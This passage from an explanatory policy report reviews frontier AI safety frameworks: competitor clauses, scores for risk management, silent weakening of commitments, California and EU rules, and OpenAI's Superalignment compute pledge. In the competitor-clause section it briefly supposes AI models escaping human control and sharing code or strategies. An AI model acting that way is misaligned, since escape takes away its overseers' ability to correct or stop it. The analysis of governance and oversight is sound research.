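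OpenAI has committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate, but the competitor clause also covers Critical capability. Read literally, the clause could let OpenAI relax even the commitment to halt if a rival acts recklessly, though OpenAI doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

The other detail concerns ordinary release decisions. Before recommending a release, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models, judged from public evidence of their safeguards. At this stage, nobody has to confirm anything rigorously or announce that a rival's weakness affected the result. OpenAI may well intend the stricter clause to govern all such cases. But the group could also find modest safeguards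 sufficient partly because other companies' safeguards are worse, without anyone thinking of this as an adjustment.

The framework uses a much better baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI measures its High threshold for biology against the tools available in 2021, and its High threshold for self-improvement against its researchers' productivity in 2024, so competitors can't change either baseline. But OpenAI allows itself a baseline that competitors can change when it decides how well to guard the model.

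### What has changed at OpenAI since

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, followed on 28 May 2026. It sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and it has no competitor clause. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy it without further safeguards. When the company accepts a risk, it has to document why, including the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish those conditions.

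Both documents apply. OpenAI said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but California's law requires OpenAI to follow the newer document. If OpenAI used the competitor clause in the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to show that the resulting risk was acceptable under the newer document. It is unclear how much protection this gives, because OpenAI largely decides what counts as acceptable and could perhaps consider the state of the market there too. EU law doesn't settle the matter either. The Code of Practice seems to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect their weights, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

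OpenAI has been revising the Preparedness Framework since August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face breach. Most of the framework dated to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The announcement doesn't mention competitors' safeguards. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified the Astra model as Critical and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, so the competitor clause was probably still in force then.

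Readers will notice if the rewrite deletes the clause, but they would find it harder to notice if OpenAI dropped it and relied instead on the Safety Advisory Group's general power to consider other companies' models.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't make safeguards depend on competitors. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This loose clause didn't specify how many organisations would have to decline to adopt similar protocols, what would follow if they did, or whether Google DeepMind would tell anyone.

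The company removed this line in September 2025, but still held that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them. It also reserved the right to adjust the recommended security level for a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This exception is narrower, and it's easier to justify when the other model's weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing an equivalent. But a model can be publicly available as a service while its weights remain private and poorly secured. In that case, securing an equivalent model just as poorly gives thieves a second target.

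Meta's February 2025 framework builds a comparison with other models into its risk threshold. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if Meta and a rival each have a model that could enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could be carried out with the other. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies the test in practice. They also pointed out that Meta weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release anything below the critical level, which could lead it to release models with lighter safeguards. Other companies might then treat those models as the baseline for their own.

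Also in February 2025, Microsoft said it considers how much a model adds to what people can do with other available tools, including "currently available open-weights models". Amazon asked whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Neither company described this as a reason to lower existing safeguards. But a baseline of whatever is currently available rises with every release, so a model that would have crossed the threshold one year may not cross it the next, even though it is just as dangerous.

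### What a company would need to know about its rival

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties with establishing each of these. None of the frameworks they examined explained how the company would deal with these difficulties.

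Companies struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They may have to judge a rival's model from published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. A company that overestimates a rival's model will wrongly think it is justified in relaxing its own safeguards.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but a competitor could cite the classification as evidence that a dangerous model is already on the market and use it to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

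The rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret, for commercial reasons or because describing them would help attackers. Testing a model from outside shows how it responds, but not everything the developer did beforehand, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different techniques, so a company that doesn't find its own methods at a rival may wrongly conclude that the rival is unprotected. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own safeguards, so they probably can't rank someone else's.

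Errors in both steps are likely to lean the same way, because a company under commercial pressure would want to conclude that its rival's model is powerful and poorly safeguarded.

Even if a company knew everything about its rival, it would still have to work out how relaxing its own safeguards would affect total risk. OpenAI's test is whether the increase is "meaningful", and Anthropic called the increase "small" in an old footnote, but neither company gave a number.

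### When one more weak model makes things worse

For deliberate misuse, the argument for competitor clauses assumes that attackers know which model is the least protected and will easily switch to it. Some won't switch, because they may not have heard of the less protected model, may lack the hardware and skill to run an open one, or may simply use the assistant they already have. If the company behind that assistant then lowers its safeguards, it helps attackers whom the rival's model had not helped.

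Attackers can also combine models. If one unguarded model is good at finding software flaws and another is good at writing convincing messages to the people who run the software, an attacker with both can do more than with either alone. The second model therefore adds risk even if both get the same overall score on a test of cyber capability.

Accidents are different because their number grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and one kind of harmful health advice seriously injures one user in a million per year with safeguards and three in a million without them. If both companies keep their safeguards, there are 200 injuries a year. If one relaxes them, there are 400, and if the other follows, there are 600. The second company adds 200 injuries, as many as the first did, even though the first had already relaxed its safeguards.

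This objection is weaker against OpenAI's clause than it might seem, because the clause applies only to the framework's three categories of severe harm, and bad health advice mostly falls outside them. But a similar problem arises with models that escape human control, which the clause does cover. Williams and colleagues use the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. With two independent models like this, the chance is about 2%, and by the same arithmetic, with ten it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The risk would be higher if escaped models could exchange code or strategies.

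### One defector and four clauses

Williams and colleagues worry about a race to the bottom, in which one company that abandons its safeguards gives all the others permission to lower theirs. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how this could happen and when it wouldn't matter.

Five developers, A to E, have equally capable models. Each year, attackers make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse each model, and safeguards stop 99% of them, so 50 attempts succeed across the industry. Then A cuts costs, and its safeguards now stop only 90%.

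B has a clause like OpenAI's. After confirming that A's safeguards are weaker, B lowers its own to 92%, which is still more protective than A's. C wouldn't have lowered its safeguards because of one outlier, but two of its rivals are now below the old standard, so it follows them. The frameworks at D and E depend on what the field as a whole is doing. Since three of the five companies are now below the old standard, D and E conclude that the field has abandoned it, and they lower their safeguards to 92% as well.

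The harm this does depends on how many of the attackers at B, C, D and E would have switched to A anyway.

| Share of the others' attackers who switch to A | Successful attacks if B to E stay at 99% | Successful attacks if B to E drop to 92% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 420 |
| Half | 320 | 460 |
| All | 500 | 500 |

The argument for competitor clauses fully holds in the bottom row, because once every attacker has moved to A, safeguards anywhere else prevent no attacks. If only half of the attackers move, the four decisions together raise the number of successful attacks by 44%. Each company adds 35 attacks, which is between 8% and 11% of the total at the time it decides, so it could credibly say that its own decision causes no meaningful increase.

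OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival slows the decline in safeguards but doesn't stop it. If A responds to losing its cost advantage by lowering its safeguards to 80%, the others can lower theirs to 82% and still meet the condition.

### Ten small increases

Safety standards can erode even if no company defects. Each company may make a decision that adds only a little risk, and these additions may go unnoticed because nobody is tracking the total. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from the way companies use marginal risk.

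As another illustration, suppose that a 5% increase in total risk counts as not meaningful, and that companies make ten such increases one after another. Each company measures its effect against the level it finds when it makes its decision. The result is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

so total risk is 63% higher than at the start, although nobody ever approved an increase of more than 5%. After fifteen such steps it has more than doubled.

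A fixed baseline would limit how far repeated small increases in risk could add up. If the industry agreed that total risk may not rise more than 20% above its level on a given date, three successive increases of 5% would be allowed (about 16% in all), but a fourth would exceed the limit. Someone would still have to estimate and track total risk, and no single company is in a position to do that for the whole industry.

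### Has anyone used one, and could outsiders check?

GovAI's brief discusses what the clauses would permit but gives no example of a company using one. The most prominent decisions of 2026 did not rely on them. Anthropic rewrote its policy without invoking its footnote, and OpenAI announced in August that it was tightening its requirements. Any use of OpenAI's clause should become public, because public acknowledgement is one of its conditions. The passages GovAI quotes from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon include no such promise. Meta may never have anything to announce, because it compares its model with others when deciding whether the threshold applies at all.

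Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate before relaxing safeguards. If a developer guards against a danger it has recognised, then removes the protection because a competitor has none, it will find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. Arguing that the harm would have happened anyway may not help either. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could claim that its mine made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

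Outsiders could verify that a clause applies only if someone independent examined both companies' safeguards. This is becoming more realistic for OpenAI. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce were starting to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. METR has also reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, so one organisation could plausibly examine two competitors. But a company that has just cut its safeguards has little reason to invite inspectors. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and test them without permission. The argument for relaxing safeguards is also strongest for these models, so a company could reasonably limit its clause to them.

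The assessors would also need a standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, called OpenAI's requirement for High models "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. If nobody can tell how good OpenAI's safeguards have to be, it's hard to tell whether they are better than another company's. A shared measure, such as the number of hours a skilled team needs to get dangerous help out of each model, would at least give the claim a definite meaning.

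A company that publishes all its evidence that a rival's model is dangerous and badly guarded also shows attackers which model to target. It could avoid this by giving the evidence to an independent assessor or a government agency before it lowers any of its own safeguards, and publishing the details once the rival has fixed the problem.

If the rival restores its safeguards, OpenAI ought to restore its own. It would have to if its promise to stay more protective than the rival is a continuing duty. But OpenAI hasn't said how often it would check, and by then it may be comparing itself with another competitor whose safeguards are weak.

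## What published frameworks leave out and how they are revised

Outsiders can argue about escape clauses and competitor clauses because they are published, but they have nothing to quote when a company's framework doesn't address a danger at all. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, looked for such gaps.

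One study scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never addresses it and 100% if the text could hardly be better. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

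The median score was 18%. Anthropic came top with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing text on every criterion, and got 54%. So a typical company could triple its score without inventing anything. (Some of that best text comes from companies that don't build the most capable models, and it may be easier to promise something you will never have to do.)

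These marks assess only what companies publish. A company that commits to outside audits gets credit even if it later picks weak auditors, while good practices that a company keeps unpublished earn nothing. SaferAI also isn't fully independent, since it helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. But SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 marks, so readers can check any score they think is unfair.

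### Acceptable risk, unknown risks and responses to failure

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a company is willing to accept, for example a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining one. Several describe the harm they want to prevent, and for misuse, xAI set it at more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. But no company stated the probability it would accept for a harm of a given size. Without that probability, nobody can check whether the safeguards are strong enough, and a company can become more tolerant of risk without changing its policy.

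The companies scored worse on finding unknown risks. Nine scored zero and the other three scored at most 10%, because they test for a fixed list of dangers and don't commit to searching for others. OpenAI used to do better. In its 2023 framework, it promised a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

Companies did best at describing who approves a release and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They were much vaguer about what they would do if their safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest on committing to halt development in that case, at 50% each, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt work on a Critical model but didn't address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully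 shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Scores for incident-handling procedures had a similar spread. NVIDIA scored 75%, partly because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that the company later dropped this promise. Of the five frameworks the paper reviewed, only Anthropic's had mentioned such planning. The promise to pause itself survived until 2026, but losing the planning commitment was bad because a company that hasn't budgeted for a pause will find it much harder to order one.

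### What a clean test result leaves out

The three wrote their review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that is deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves. Their main complaint is that developers write as if their tests and lists of dangers were more reliable than they are. They illustrate this by adding missing qualifiers to the companies' sentences. They insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that a safety standard "is appropriate" for its current models, and "we assess to" into Google DeepMind's description of measures for models that pose severe risks.

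The missing words matter because of false negatives, cases where a model has a dangerous capability and the tests don't find it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has such a capability, and its tests would catch the capability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. (These numbers are invented.) If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous anyway is

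(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. The test has done a lot of good, but a 5% chance of an unguarded weapons adviser is still serious, and it vanishes from view if the framework simply sorts models into those above and below the threshold.

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate this kind of leftover risk, the chance that they failed to anticipate a danger at all, and the chance that their safeguards won't work. The developer should then either stop or explain why continuing is worthwhile. Collman and colleagues accept that many of these numbers would be guesses. A rough estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by some unforeseen route would count, because critics could at least dispute it. None of the five frameworks had a process for producing such estimates.

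Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand them well enough. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that the threats it wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. It's hard to see how it could make that case about persuasive models without understanding them better.

How much numbers would help depends on how well they are justified and measured. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats a framework as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the developer infers it from test results and sorts models into levels. The framework has to measure the right thing, and different people using it should get the same answer. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe by examples such as thousands of deaths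 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Anthropic didn't justify drawing the line there rather than at, say, 100,000 deaths, and a company could argue for whichever line puts its model in a lower level. Kasirzadeh also found no mechanism for holding developers accountable when they classify a dangerous model too low, and suggested tying financial obligations to the accuracy of the classification.

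This means a published probability wouldn't be worth much if nobody outside the company could check how the company arrived at it. It doesn't refute the MIRI argument for publishing the numbers, which is that people could then attack them.

### Judging young policies by their direction

One reply to both critiques is that these policies are new and people should judge them by whether they are improving. Stelling and colleagues partly agree. They call the low scores natural for a field this new and think vague, flexible text may be appropriate if a framework is meant to help a company learn. Such text is much less suitable if outsiders are supposed to use the framework to hold the company to account.

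Collman and colleagues answer that society could afford to learn slowly about cars, which were mass-produced for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Crashes killed many people, but the harm they could do was limited. They see no such limit for advanced AI, where the worst case is extinction. How convincing this answer is depends on how plausible one finds that worst case, although they think much milder fears would be enough to condemn the current frameworks.

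The reply also contains a testable claim, that the policies get better as companies revise them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested something close to this by comparing old and new versions line by line and checking whether readers could have learned what had changed from each company's own account.

### How to count a silent revision

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counts as material, rather than mere rewording, if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is (for example, by changing "will" to "may"), what the company will disclose or what follows from a result.

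Each material change then gets one of three labels, based on the changelog, announcement or other explanation the company published. A change is "announced" if someone who read only that explanation would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is "partly announced" if the explanation identifies the kind of commitment but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is "silent". The labels describe the public record, not the company's motives.

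The competitor clause that OpenAI added in April 2025 counts as announced because it appears in the changelog. In the same revision, the company dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access. That change counts as silent because it appears in none of the changelog's twelve items. A Google DeepMind change fits the middle label, between announced and silent. The company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. In September 2025 the company removed the "2x" and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

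There are two versions of the silent revision rate, depending on how one treats the middle label:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's revision had 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partly announced and 10 silent. The strict rate is (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%. The same calculation for every revision that came with an account gives these figures:

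| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 version to 2025 version | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 version to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
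| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so it has no rate. Leaving it out lowers the overall rate. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71%.

One of the silent changes was to Anthropic's original promise to pause when its safeguards weren't ready. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and let two executives approve substitute measures that gave the same level of assurance. A promise to pause some training remained, but the company didn't list the removal of the general promise in its changelog.

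### Which way the commitments moved

Of the 306 existing commitments that companies materially changed, they weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 (75%). This figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments, so it is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that young policies improve with age. If every addition counts as an improvement, the share of changes for the worse drops to 48%. The 75% also includes changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without those, it drops to 70%.

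Companies have mostly loosened their old promises while adding many new ones. Among the loosened promises, Microsoft now plans to discuss improvements to its framework at least yearly instead of every six months, and Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights if it couldn't secure them. Whether the changes are progress depends on which promises were loosened and which were added, so counting them isn't enough to judge.

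Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% under the strict reading. Zhu considers two explanations. One draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and described how specialisation stops anyone in an organisation from seeing all of its small deviations at once. People writing a changelog might likewise describe the themes they had in mind and miss the individual promises that changed. That would explain why changes are silent, but not why weakenings are silent more often. The other explanation, that organisations talk more readily about what they add than about what they loosen, fits the pattern better.

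The pattern is weaker than it looks, though. Under the lenient reading the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings silent against 30% of strengthenings. Companies were about as likely to hint at a weakening as at a strengthening, but less likely to make clear what it was. The statistical test also treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share authors and a changelog. In a cruder check by revision, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The tendency is probably real, but it would be unwise to base an accusation on it.

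### How much to trust the numbers

Zhu wrote the rules for coding the changes and settled the disputed cases, knowing the hoped-for result. Claude, Anthropic's model, did most of the initial coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them. Later checks also used Claude models, and no other human coded anything independently. Using Anthropic's models is a little awkward because Anthropic's own revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes, although Anthropic's strict rate of 62% is close to the 66% for everyone else.

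The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On the second question, two further Claude models scored about 0.6 against the study's labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The removal of Anthropic's promise to delete weights shows why agreement was low. Anthropic explained in 2026 that it was replacing its unilateral commitments with more realistic ones, but did not mention that promise. Zhu first labelled the removal partly announced and later changed it to announced, and either label is defensible.

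Such decisions had a large combined effect on the lenient rate, which fell from 53% to about 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows. The strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. The revisions went against the study's own thesis, which is reassuring about the author's good faith. But the lenient figure is clearly uncertain, and anyone quoting it should mention the revision.

The result also depends on how one divides a text into commitments. If a company makes five changes and announces three, its silent rate is 40%. If another reader counts one of the silent changes as three separate promises, four of seven changes are silent and the rate rises to 57%, although the company has done nothing differently. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Even by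 this generous count, readers who relied on the companies' accounts would have missed much of what changed.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. Its framework duties cover large developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must justify a change within 30 days only if it is a "material modification". DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law doesn't define this term. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

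The missing definition makes it hard to say whether xAI broke the law. Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision and no published explanation for any of them. If the law covers xAI and the revision was a material modification, the company had to publish a justification by the end of July. But Zhu's definition applies to single commitments, while the law refers to the framework as a whole, so the 44 changes don't establish that the revision was a material modification.

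Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must also record in a changelog how and why a framework changed, which is somewhat more demanding than the justification California requires. But a company could probably satisfy the Code by writing that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive in light of experience. Readers would learn the reason for the change and its general subject, but not which promises the company had dropped.

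Microsoft used to hold these discussions every six months and now holds them at least once a year. Its changelog explained the move as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That is a good reason, but it doesn't reveal that the discussions will be half as frequent, whereas a list of changes would have given the old and new schedules. The change also suggests that a legal minimum can weaken a more ambitious promise.

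Longer explanations don't solve this. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was giving up its unilateral pause, but it clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. There is also no sign so far that the law has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five since, though eight revisions are too few to conclude much from.

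Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. The easiest way to show what changed is a redline, a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, though not for version 3.0. For the one revision Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history published with it omitted one and described another vaguely. A redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they weaken a promise, so it works best alongside such a list.

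Such a duty would also have to cover the right documents. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate compliance frameworks for regulators, and a rule that applies only to those might not cover the better-known policies that contain most of their promises. The duty would also have to cover quiet replacements. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number, and the new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

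Companies would also need to keep old versions available. Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, which is more than California requires. But when Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, they were no longer on the site that hosts the document, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

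## Public pledges on safety, from OpenAI's compute promise to the 2026 White House accord

Safety frameworks run to many pages, so readers can compare one version with the next. Companies have also made much shorter safety promises, in their own announcements or jointly with governments. These promises often fit on a page or less and have no changelog.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. They were to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. (Compute is processing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models.)

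This pledge is fairly concrete, with a share, a baseline and a term. But OpenAI did not say under what circumstances it would stop, name anyone to check that it kept the pledge, or set a schedule. One person familiar with the team's work told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that OpenAI never explained to the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 (an invented figure), the possible schedules would look like this.

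| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading would require four times as much compute from OpenAI as the others. OpenAI could still keep its promise under the back-loaded reading by delivering nearly all of the compute between July 2026 and July 2027.

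Because the baseline is fixed, the pledge also takes up a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. Suppose its total compute doubles every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. Five units are then about 0.6% of the total, and 20 units are 2.5%. The announcement was easy to misread as a promise to put a fifth of OpenAI's future compute into controlling superintelligence.

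The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 and reassigned those who remained. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

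The sources said the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that the allocation fell far short of the promise. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely turned them down. Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win an argument about compute. Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned. Another said the problem had been there from the start.

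This is strong evidence that OpenAI treated the team badly, but weaker evidence that it broke the pledge. At 5% a year, the team should have received a little over 4% of the July 2023 amount in its ten months, so OpenAI could have been on schedule and still given it "nothing close to 20%". Tech Brew reports a more damaging figure from a later New Yorker investigation, which found that the team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the July 2023 compute, OpenAI delivered less than half of what even the 5% schedule required, but the shortfall is smaller if it is a share of a fast-growing total. Neither figure rules out that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later, although disbanding the team would then seem odd.

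### OpenAI's answer to the senators

OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. That summer, five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked the company what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what the percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*).

OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also denied ever promising the compute to the Superalignment team. The text of the 2023 pledge partly supports the denial, because OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute.

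But the 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and "safety-related research" is a much wider category. It could include testing the next chatbot for ordinary faults, which a company has to do before selling it. If OpenAI defines safety loosely enough, it might reach 20% without changing anything.

Only people inside OpenAI had the numbers to settle the question, and they had good reason to keep quiet. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously partly for fear of losing theirs. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. In its reply to the senators, the company promised not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements. But while the team was asking for compute and not getting it, those agreements discouraged the people best placed to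 report this.

### The Charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, includes an older promise that does specify a trigger. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

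This is roughly the reverse of the competitor clause in OpenAI's later framework, which lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. The Charter obliges OpenAI to give way when a rival is careful. It also sets a failure condition for OpenAI's own plan, since it describes how the company could lose the race and what it would then do. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself must judge that the competitor is safe, ahead, and likely to succeed soon, and the company's leaders could doubt at least one of these almost indefinitely.

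Within about a year, an investment deal with Microsoft threatened the clause. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put it at the top of a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. By this account, Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange.

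Amodei's 80% seems a bit high, because OpenAI could stop competing with a safer project, or lend it staff and chips, without merging with it. But the provision did give control over a merger, the most complete form of assistance, to an investor who had no reason to want one.

It isn't clear whether the promise still stands. According to Tech Brew, insiders say the Charter no longer guides OpenAI's behaviour, but that falls short of a formal repeal. A company that ignores a promise without withdrawing it leaves outsiders worse informed than one that drops it openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

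### Eight commitments to the White House

Later in July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

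The July version covered only models more powerful overall than anything then released. A company catching up could therefore have released a model as good as the best on the market without having to test it. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own current best.

The companies said at the outset that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. This expiry condition is more than most pledges have, but it doesn't specify which government's rules would count or how closely they would have to match. A company might reasonably think that California's law on safety frameworks replaces its promise to report on safety, or that a state law can't end a promise made to the federal government. Nobody is responsible for deciding, and a company that believes its commitments have expired doesn't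 have to announce it.

The White House also did not set up any way to monitor the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original wording, and applied them to all sixteen companies. A company scored a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

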